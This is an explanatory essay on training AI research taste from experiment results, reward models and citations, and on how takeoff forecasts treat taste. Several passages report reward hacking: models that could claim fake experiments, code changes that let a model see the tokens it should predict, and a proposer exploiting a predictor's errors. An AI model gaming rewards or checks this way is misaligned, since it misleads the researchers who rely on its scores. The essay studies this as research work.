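# Whether AI research taste can be trained without human judgment as a reward signal

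## What research taste is and what it means to train it

Research taste is judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and what their results show. Researchers use the term for whatever makes one person's projects tend to pay off while an equally hard-working colleague's do not. It has become a question for AI because AI systems now do much of the coding in machine learning research, which leaves the choice of what to code, and because some people who forecast very fast AI progress assume that machines will become better than the best people at that choice. AI systems acquire many of their skills from a reward signal, a numerical score for the quality of their output during training. This score is easy to supply for arithmetic, but it is much less obvious where a score for taste could come from, other than from people who already have taste.

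### The parts of taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests AI systems against human experts, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The first of these skills is problem selection. The other two apply once the problem is fixed, and together they make up experimental taste.

Other writers define research taste differently. The AI researcher Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term only for the first part, roughly the ability to choose good problems. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. It counts noticing that an odd result deserves a closer look as strategic. That seems right, and it means the parts overlap, because an anomaly in one experiment can become the next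 problem to study.

More fundamentally, definitions of taste differ on whether it can be wrong. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats taste as one researcher's preferences among ideas for the same request, so two researchers can differ without either being wrong. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term scientific impact. On that view, a judgment of taste is a forecast that later events can refute. Training taste without human judgment requires something like the forecasting view, because only the researcher can say whether a system has matched that researcher's preferences.

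In practice the two overlap a good deal, at least among people. Gu and colleagues trained two models, each to predict one PhD researcher's preferences. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered 75% of the second researcher's pairs of ideas correctly, compared with 80% for the model trained on the second researcher's own ratings. A model trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, ordered 46% correctly. Two people are a tiny sample, but they had a lot of taste in common that Haiku did not share.

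### Taste and implementation in one example

A sample task in *TasteVal* separates taste from implementation fairly clearly. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The training script is fixed apart from a few settings, and the budget is 40 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models. The score is the model's average error in predicting text, with every language counting equally, although the raw text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

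So Zulu matters as much to the score as Mandarin does, but an equal share of the budget is about 55.5 million tokens per language, and the Zulu pool would have to repeat between four and five times to fill it. Experimental design includes deciding whether that is better than giving Zulu less and Turkish more, and whether the first experiment should test the split between languages or the removal of spam and cookie notices. It also includes choosing a baseline and what to measure. The researcher in the sample exchange starts with equal shares, no filtering and default settings, and asks for the error in each language and the number of repeats, as well as the average, to help decide what to try next.

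Implementation is all the work between the request and the resulting number, including reading the files, counting tokens, building the selection, launching the run, and fixing bugs. In *TasteVal*, a separate AI agent called the Coder does this work for every contestant, human or machine, so a contestant who can't program might still do well. The Coder's instructions forbid it from filling in missing research decisions or putting conclusions in its reports.

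The next step is interpretation. If a filtered selection lowers the average error slightly, the gain could be real or due to luck, and training on the same documents in a different random order would help show which. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human contestants measured this run-to-run spread in their very first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than the spread. Claude Fable 5.1, a much larger Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run with a different random seed.

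The task leaves out problem selection, because the people who wrote it had already decided that choosing text for a tiny nine-language model was worth 40 GPU-hours.

### How a reward teaches

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its weights determine. The most direct way to improve it is imitation, in which people supply good answers and training makes those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need those answers. Instead, the model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The output can be a proof, a program, or a paragraph proposing a research idea.

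A raw score is not much use by itself, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Training needs a baseline to compare it with. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the score that the first should expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the need for that second model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which much of the work on training taste uses. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and takes the group's average as the baseline. Each output then gets an advantage:

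advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four outputs succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The successful output is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4), or about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful output and lowers the probability of the tokens in each failure a third as strongly. To keep the steps small, training also caps how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

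The advantage depends only on how an output compares with the others from the same prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This has two consequences for taste. If all four outputs succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns essentially nothing from the group. The size of the gap between rewards also has no effect. Rewards of 0.481, 0.480, 0.480 and 0.480 yield the same 1.73 and −0.58 as before, so a run that scores slightly higher by luck can change the model as much as a breakthrough.

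How the reward treats failed runs also affects what the model learns. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ways to improve a training method whose baseline accuracy was 48%, and ran the proposals automatically. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines the reward for this kind of set-up as the accuracy the idea reached, or 0 if the code failed to run. If four ideas score 0.52, 0.48, 0.45 and 0, their advantages are about 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and −1.72. The idea that scored 0.45 is still reinforced, even though it did worse than the baseline. By far the strongest training signal is to avoid ideas whose code crashes, which is useful to learn but is hardly research taste.

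### Where the score comes from

For some tasks, a simple program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, coding and logic, rewarding it for correct final answers and the right format. Nobody showed the model how to reason or graded its working. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A research proposal has no answer key. People can rate proposals instead, but training can require far more ratings than experts could provide. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained on more than 5 million outputs (10,400 steps of 512 each). Developers therefore collect human ratings for a modest number of outputs and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings and score the rest. Gu and colleagues did this for research ideas. Their two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas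 on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and a reward model learned each person's ratings. A smaller model then learned through GRPO to generate ideas that the reward model scored highly, with no further human ratings.

Both kinds of score invite reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A reward model only approximates the judgment of the people behind it, and a system in training will find the places where the approximation is poor. Gu and colleagues feared that an idea generator would score well through polished prose, repackaged literature, or claims to have finished experiments that never took place. They had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and subtracted penalties for weaknesses such as lack of novelty. DeepSeek-AI used no reward models for reasoning tasks because of the risk of reward hacking. It did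 use preference-based rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

Measured results are harder to game, but it can still happen. One task Si and colleagues set was to train a small language model to predict text better in a fixed time. Several times during early development, the proposed changes lowered the error by letting the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to rewrite the test so that it revealed one token at a time.

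### The candidate signals

People learning research taste have the same trouble getting feedback. Olah writes that testing a research idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets real feedback only a few times a year. Most of the exercises in that essay provide faster but worse feedback. They include having a mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, watching what happens when someone else tries one of your ideas, and reading the history of science.

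The proposals for training machines are close to that list. One is an outcome reward, computed from the measured result of an experiment. Another is downstream capability gain, which is how much a trained model improves when the idea is adopted. A third source is the published record, especially community feedback such as citations, and a fourth is expert ratings, which play the role of the mentor. Taste may also improve as models become more capable in general, without a reward of its own.

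### Four degrees of human involvement

These signals differ in how much human judgment they contain and at what point it enters. It helps to distinguish four degrees:

- (a) People rate each idea.
- (b) Training draws on stored human judgments, such as citations.
- (c) People choose only the task and the scoring rule.
- (d) The system also chooses its own problems and measures.

"Without human judgment" means something different at each degree. At degree (a), the phrase is false, and a developer could claim at most that the finished system works without supervision.

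At degree (b), "without human judgment" means that nobody has to be asked for new judgments. To train a model, Tong and colleagues assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and used citation counts to label the better paper in each pair. No expert graded the papers for this purpose, but the labels still consist entirely of human judgments, made earlier and for other reasons. The work of Gu and colleagues starts at degree (a) and moves into (b), because once the ratings are collected, the reward model can keep applying them to new ideas indefinitely.

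At degree (c) the claim becomes substantial, because no person's opinion of an idea, past or present, counts toward its score. Si and colleagues' experiments are at this degree, but people still fixed the research problem, starting code, data and metric. They looked for open-ended problems with well-established baselines and benchmarks, and Olah's narrow definition of taste covers only this kind of problem selection. A system can therefore learn experimental taste at degree (c) while people still supply the rest.

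The phrase would be true without qualification only at degree (d). The nearest attempts use self-play, in which a system sets its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents small programming puzzles and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Inventing a puzzle earns 1 minus the rate at which the model solves it, except that a puzzle it always or never solves earns nothing. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, compared with 0.125 for one solved seven times in eight. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks with checkable intermediate steps. On AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents, its agent scored 59.67 when trained only on tasks the system made, compared with 62.65 for reinforcement learning on human-annotated tasks.

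These systems choose their own problems, but people still choose how to measure progress, and the problems are exercises rather than research. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example and goes furthest in removing human material. It starts two models from random weights. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict their output. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by printing random bytes. After trying several possibilities at small scale, they chose to reward programs that build on what the learner has recently learned. They also tuned the training settings by checking the learner's error on ordinary web text and DNA. The models trained on no human-made data, but people had to interpret experiments to decide what should count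 as progress.

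## What takeoff forecasts assume about AI research taste

In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period between when AI systems automate AI research and when they become far better than people at almost everything. How long it lasts depends heavily on how fast AI systems improve at research taste.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the first detailed treatment of that question in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of a takeoff lasting about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Selection covers thinking up experiments, ranking them and working out what the results imply, so it amounts to research taste. The forecast's timeline starts with the superhuman coder, an AI that implements experiments as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to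 run 30 copies for every human researcher.

### Why compute becomes the scarce input

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that such a system would speed up coding about 100-fold, but research as a whole only about fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for training runs, because the chips would be no faster, and decide what each result meant and what to run next. Most of the fivefold gain would come from using compute better, for instance by concentrating it on the most important project for a while, or by catching bugs before they spoil a run.

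Speeding up the researchers runs into the same limit. If everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that progress would go only about 7 times as fast. The evidence for that figure is thin. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut this to 40%, because frontier research uses more compute, and extrapolated from that number.

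Better taste gets around the limit because it raises the value of each experiment without requiring more of them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much from the same compute. He recalled that in the project's newer model, unlimited coding labor would speed up research by at most perhaps 15-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same reasoning to answer people who think that slow steps must cap the whole process. If half of researchers' time goes to implementation that AI can't speed up, faster thinking can at most double the pace, but choosing much better experiments could more than double it.

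### Choosing the best of T ideas

An earlier simulation by Lifland, described in *Pseudocode for the model*, defines taste as a number. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own running time and gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain relative to the staff time it needs, so a team with taste 1 picks at random.

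Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all experiments take equally long and that their values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most ideas are then worth less than the average, and a few are worth several times as much. The expected value of the best of T ideas is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

With four ideas, the worst is worth 1/4 on average. Each of the others is worth more than the one below it, by 1/3, 1/2 and then 1, so the best is worth 2.08. With 16 ideas, the best is worth 3.38. A team that looks through 16 ideas before each experiment therefore gets 62% more from the same compute than a team that looks through 4. Returns diminish, though, and a team with a taste of 4 would need a taste of 36 to double its yield.

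How fast they diminish depends on how much the ideas vary in value. Lifland's simulation draws the values from a lognormal distribution, which has a fatter tail. If the mean is still 1 and the logarithm of the values has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 4 ideas averages about 2.2 and the best of 16 about 4.2, nearly double. Taste is worth most in fields where a few ideas account for most of the value.

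The simulation also makes choosing ideas easier than it really is. The simulated team knows the exact gain from every idea it draws, whereas real researchers have to guess. Much of what people call good taste is estimating those gains more accurately for the same list of ideas.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

The next milestone in the 2025 forecast is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher at everything, including research taste, and shares the superhuman coder's advantages in speed and numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would take to get from the superhuman coder to this milestone if they did all the research themselves, without more training compute. Their estimate depends on what the superhuman coder still lacks when it arrives.

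| What the step requires | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, because the first superhuman coder already has the other skills | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data or without ground truth | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

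Together these give a 15% chance of no delay and otherwise a median of 4 years. But Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that help from the AIs would multiply the pace of progress by 5 at the start of the step and by 25 at its end, so the step takes a median of only 0.3 years in their simulation. Four professional forecasters they consulted estimated 0.55 years.

The 15% covers the possibility that AI systems gain research taste as they gain coding ability. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Perhaps a great scientist differs from a great engineer mainly in what each knows, rather than in how they plan or notice that they are stuck.

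A reward for taste would come under the 55% for new training environments. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a system that manages a team of superhuman coders on tasks such as replicating a paper or improving on the best published result. It might also have to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or the most promising breakthroughs in the six months after its training data ends. They concede that ground truth for such tasks seems very hard to get, and that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker".

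That concession is too broad for some of the tasks and about right for others. An experiment provides its own ground truth if somebody pays for the compute to run it, and a benchmark score can show whether a system has beaten the best published result. But somebody has to decide which of the last six months' papers were breakthroughs, and six months is usually too short for citations to show it.

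Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that coding has the same problem. No automatic test shows whether code is secure, clean and faithful to what a scientist wanted. If a superhuman coder exists, somebody has found a way to train those qualities, and the same method might work for research with some tinkering. This argument is fair for the parts of taste that resemble code review, such as spotting a confounded experiment, but weaker for judgments whose consequences take months to appear.

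If the coder's training methods don't carry over, the problem falls under the 30% that the forecast assigns to needing a scientific advance. Kokotajlo and Lifland think people would make even that advance in years, not decades, and cite the progress from AlphaGo, which mastered Go, to EfficientZero, which learned games from far less experience. Both systems trained on games with a built-in score, so the precedent is encouraging about learning from less data but has little bearing on learning where nobody can keep score. Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that most barriers to a superhuman researcher would have blocked the superhuman coder too. The lack of ground truth for research taste is the obvious exception, because a coder can be trained against tests.

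### How taste enters the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, a simulation in three stages. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second stage ends when AI's research taste matches the top human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence, although in some runs progress slows long before that.

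Research proceeds at a rate that is the product of two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput combines coding labor with experimental compute, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Throughput is then multiplied by taste. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and in the December version a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7. The distribution is lognormal, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, and the company's taste is the average across the AI systems and the remaining researchers.

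The model measures AI taste on the same scale, and each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) adds a fixed number of standard deviations. The rule continues beyond the human range, where nobody can check it. At nine standard deviations above the median, it gives a taste of about 45 before applying the model's ceiling on taste.

### The taste-only singularity

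Once AI does all the research, improvements in its taste can lead to further improvements. Better taste produces more progress from the same experiments, that progress makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms yield AI with better taste. If taste improves fast enough to make up for the easy ideas running out, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no new chips and no better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

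Lifland described the condition to AXRP as a contest between two numbers:

- M is how many factors of ten taste gains when software efficiency improves tenfold.
- β is how many factors of ten the accumulated total of research effort has to grow to produce that tenfold improvement.

The singularity requires M to be greater than β. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, M was 0.248 and β was 0.315. A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore required about 2.07 times as much accumulated research but made taste only about 1.77 times better. Each doubling of taste needed about 2.4 times as much research as the one before. Research went only twice as fast, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

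These are medians of very uncertain inputs. When the simulation drew from the full range of Lifland's settings, a taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of runs. Takeoff can still be fast without one, because companies keep adding chips and coding keeps improving. In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years.

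The forecasters revised their numbers twice in 2026. In the first update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They hardly changed the takeoff settings. In the second update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they began to simulate the training run that turns a better algorithm into a better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

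They also revisited taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 and the slope, which governs how quickly AI moves through the human range, from 2.1 to 2.3. With the other December settings unchanged, this would raise M to about 0.29, still slightly below β. Their colleague Brendan Halstead chose 4.35 and 2.69, which would put M at about 0.36, above β. Kokotajlo's slope was already 3, which also puts M above Lifland's β. The three worked on the same model with much the same evidence, but their taste settings put M on different sides of β.

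### Measured and guessed inputs

β is the best-grounded of these inputs. The forecasters start the simulation in the 2010s and set β so that the simulated history resembles the real one. They therefore infer β from data, though they don't measure it directly.

To estimate how much research taste varies between people, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their 2025 forecast. The median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff were all at its median. Counting taste alone, the figure was 3.25. Nobody has observed either kind of company, and the respondents weren't a random sample. Kokotajlo and Lifland still squared the 3.25 to get about 10, and used that to raise the speedup from 25-fold for a superhuman researcher to 250-fold for a "superintelligent"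 one.

The forecasters guessed the slope mostly by analogy, assuming that AI taste would move through the human range about as quickly as AI had in other domains. This probably overestimates the speed, because AI has tended to pass people in domains where developers had a good training signal. Lifland told AXRP that the slope was the most important parameter behind a taste-driven takeoff and that essentially nobody had studied it, at least publicly. *TasteVal* has since begun to provide measurements for experimental taste.

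Estimates of how far AI research taste could exceed that of the best humans are guesses with no data behind them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that experiment selection could improve on the best humans by a factor of 1,000 or more, mainly because they see no sign of human ability leveling off at the top. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea, finds that it soon gets too deep to stand, and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

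In the model, taste rises with effective compute whatever the training consists of, and there is no reward signal. Lifland acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and he moves his dates for the automated coder somewhat later in case data proves to be a bottleneck. If taste needs data that better algorithms can't generate, such as new expert judgments, then the slope is too steep and M is too high.

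## The case for training taste on experiment results

Outcome rewards, which come from the measured results of experiments, could teach taste without more expert judgments. Whether a change lowers a model's error doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it or on how well its proposer described it. Expert ratings are predictions of such results, and they can be poor ones. Si and colleagues cite their own earlier studies, in which ideas from language models often looked convincing to expert reviewers but proved ineffective when people carried them out.

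A model trained on experts' ratings also learns their mistakes, whereas a model trained on results can learn that an idea works even if most experts would reject it. Go programs passed the best human players largely by learning from wins and losses. It is also easier to get more results than more experts. A company can double the number of results by renting twice as many chips, although each result is costly and noisy.

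### From an idea to a score

Si and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far. They built a system that takes an idea in plain English and returns a score. A language model receives the idea and the baseline code, then writes ten versions of the necessary changes. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model gets the error log and up to two more tries. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which finds free GPUs. A worker program then runs the experiment and uploads the results, and the idea scores 0 if the code crashes.

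They gave the system two research problems:

- **Post-training.** The task is to improve on GRPO as a way of teaching a small language model to solve math problems. The score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a validation set within a fixed time.
- **Pre-training.** The task is to speed up nanoGPT, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set level of error as fast as possible. During search and training, every run lasted 25 minutes and the score was 1 divided by the final error, so that all runs took equally long.

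An idea could be anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own post-training ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. An outcome reward therefore depends on the coder as well as the idea, and half of a researcher's good ideas may score 0 for reasons unrelated to taste.

### Search with an unchanged model

Si and colleagues first used the scores for evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights alone and puts earlier results into its prompt. The model began with a batch of 50 or 80 ideas. In the next round, half the prompts showed it ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants combining their strengths. The other half showed it a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. Later rounds shifted toward variants. The best results within ten rounds were:

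| Problem | Baseline | Best from search | Best human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT (training time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human entry for post-training came from the best student in a Stanford graduate class. The search's lead of 0.6 points amounts to a tie, because its result is the best of about 500 ideas scored on the same validation set. The human entry for nanoGPT led a public leaderboard in December 2025, and the search's recipe took more than nine times as long as that entry.

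The winning post-training idea still illustrates the case for training on results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a plainer training rule, without two of GRPO's standard safeguards, worked better here, and then tuned the settings around it. A reviewer could easily have marked that idea down as a step backward.

The search also benefited somewhat from earlier results. GPT-5 found better nanoGPT ideas through this search than by proposing the same number of ideas independently. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas.

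This kind of search reaches degree (c), where people choose only the task and the scoring rule. The system in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also reaches it, since no human chooses an experiment after launch. Its agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most human researchers never propose anything that new either.

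Search can produce a good recipe, but it leaves the model's taste unchanged. To improve the model, training has to change its weights.

### Reinforcement learning on the same scores

Si and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on the same two problems with GRPO. At each training step, they sampled 256 ideas for post-training and ran them in parallel on 256 GPUs. For nanoGPT, they sampled 128 ideas and ran them in parallel on 1,024 GPUs.

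The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in 40 steps on post-training, and from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 steps on nanoGPT. The best idea in each batch fluctuated but did not improve.

Even the rise in the average could come entirely from learning to avoid crashes. The unmodified baselines would score 0.48 on post-training and about 0.307 on nanoGPT, and the average idea was still well below them at the end, mainly because crashed ideas count as 0. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, the reported averages would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71% on post-training and from 63% to 80% on nanoGPT.

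Other measurements fit that explanation. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. Training also narrowed the model's ideas to a few safe, similar ones, an effect called mode collapse. In the first nanoGPT batch, 51 of the 128 ideas either swapped one standard normalization layer for another or averaged the weights from recent checkpoints. In the last batch, 119 of the 128 did.

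### Why average reward favors safe ideas

Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold idea scores 0.70 one time in twenty and otherwise crashes, scoring 0. The bold idea averages 0.035, so training for average reward will nearly eliminate it. But a batch of 128 bold ideas has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.95¹²⁸) of including at least one that scores 0.70, while a batch of safe ideas never scores above 0.50. The bold batch is far more useful to a researcher, who can keep the best result and discard the rest.

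Collapse can happen even between equally good ideas. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. Training for average reward pushes each outcome up or down by

push = probability of the outcome × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose two ideas each earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and the model proposes the first idea 30% of the time and the second 20%. The average reward is 0.5, so both ideas beat it by 0.5, and multiplying by how often each is proposed gives pushes of 0.15 and 0.10. The first idea gets the larger push only because the model already proposed it more often, and its growing lead makes its next push larger still. This could help explain the nanoGPT run, where the two ideas that took over already made up 40% of the first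 batch.

To keep ideas varied, Si and colleagues penalized ideas that shared many words with those from the previous step. The ideas stayed varied, but the results were not markedly better than before. A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but then the reward stopped rising. Adding earlier ideas and their results to the prompt didn't clearly help either. They stopped all three runs early, so these are weak negative results.

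Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the group, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one. In their simplified setting, the model can then settle into proposing each outcome in proportion to its reward. The method reduced collapse in a grid world, on puzzles with several valid answers and in molecule design. Applying it to research ideas would be harder, because somebody has to decide when two differently worded proposals are the same idea. A model that proposes ideas in proportion to reward would also pick one scoring 0.52 only slightly more often than one scoring 0.48.

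### Rewarding the best attempt

A more direct remedy is to reward a model for the best of several attempts, so that failures don't lower the reward as long as one attempt succeeds. In the example above, this would favor the bold ideas. However, according to *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning from the best of K attempts is K times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning, which is a serious drawback when every attempt is a training run.

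Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used a softer version. Their method, TTT-Discover, replaces the GRPO advantage with one that grows exponentially with the reward R:

advantage = e^(βR) ÷ (group average of e^(βR)) − 1

A larger β gives more weight to the best attempt. The four ideas in the earlier GRPO example scored 0.52, 0.48, 0.45 and 0, and GRPO reinforced the first three, including one that was worse than the baseline. With β at 35, the advantages are 2.00, −0.26, −0.74 and −1.00, so only the best idea becomes more probable. The method adjusts β during training because a large value makes the early steps unstable and a small one gives late improvements too little weight to learn from. It also lets the model start from promising earlier solutions.

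Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on one problem at a time, with 25,600 attempts per problem at a cost of around $500. One problem was to write a fast GPU program for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The best program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a past contest. Without this training, the model's best program from 25,600 attempts took 5,390 microseconds. In another GPU contest, the method did not beat the top human entry. On a combinatorics problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but the model reached 0.380906 without the training.

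The comparison is a little unfair to the untrained model, which started every attempt from scratch. Some of the gap may come from reusing good solutions, which is search, rather than from changed weights.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to this approach. A small network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each token. A token earns extra reward when the language model departs from its most probable choices and the network's prediction is unusually poor. Compared with TTT-Discover, the bonus improved the average result on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. The programs also varied more in structure. Feng and colleagues caution that a poorly predicted token doesn't necessarily mean a new idea, but the bonus evidently helped more than Si and colleagues' word-overlap penalty.

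Both methods change a model's weights at degree (c), and they show that training on results can improve the best attempt as well as the average. They provide much less evidence about taste as a general skill, because the trained model only has to solve one problem and checking an attempt is far quicker than training a language model.

### Training that carries over to new problems

Taste should help with problems a researcher hasn't met before. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Each of its 50 tasks specified a type of language model, its size, a training budget and a standard recipe to improve. Qwen3.8-27B learned to propose improvements on 40 tasks and was then tested on the other 10.

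Running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, so GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, predicted most of the results. Its prompt included records of real experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a study of more than 2,600 experiments, adding such records raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Lin and colleagues also gave a bonus to proposals whose basic mechanism was rare within their group, and ranked any repeat of an earlier proposal below every valid new one.

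A predicted result can be wrong, so a model rewarded for it can learn to exploit the predictor's errors, which is a form of reward hacking. This happened when the records stayed fixed. GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that a certain optimizer change would help one type of model, and by step 64 that change made up 79% of the proposals for that type. By step 128, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

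To correct this, Lin and colleagues ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the real results to its records. They did this three times in the main training run, bringing the total to 200 real experiments, including the first 100. After the first correction, the bad optimizer change fell to 8% of proposals.

They then ran the trained model's proposals for real on the held-out tasks. The gains below are for standard language models that write one token after another, in thousandths of a bit of prediction error per byte of text:

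| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 experiment records | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 17.1 | 23.4 |

This time the best ideas improved along with the average. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues removed all Qwen3 models from training and from the records. On those models, training raised the average gain from 3.5 to 53.7, while GPT-6 Sol with records from the other model families reached 21.6.

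This is the strongest evidence so far that training on results can teach a form of experimental taste that transfers. But the tasks are closely related, since they all involve finding a better recipe for training a language model. Best of four is also an easier test than best of 128, because a model can improve at it just by proposing fewer bad ideas, and the share of harmful proposals did fall from 70% to 39%.

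Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, used a similar shortcut with agents that write and refine complete solutions to machine learning tasks. They actually ran about 10% of the groups of solutions and used those results to correct the predicted scores for the rest. Training was three to four times faster than with real results alone and worked at least as well. The trained agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, beat open-weight agents with 48 and 120 billion on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. Since the trained agents also did their own coding, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was in taste rather than coding.

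Both systems are at degree (c) wherever a real result sets the reward. The predictions include some of the stored human judgment of degree (b), because a language model's guess about what will work depends partly on what researchers have written.

### Faraday, an agent trained to replicate papers

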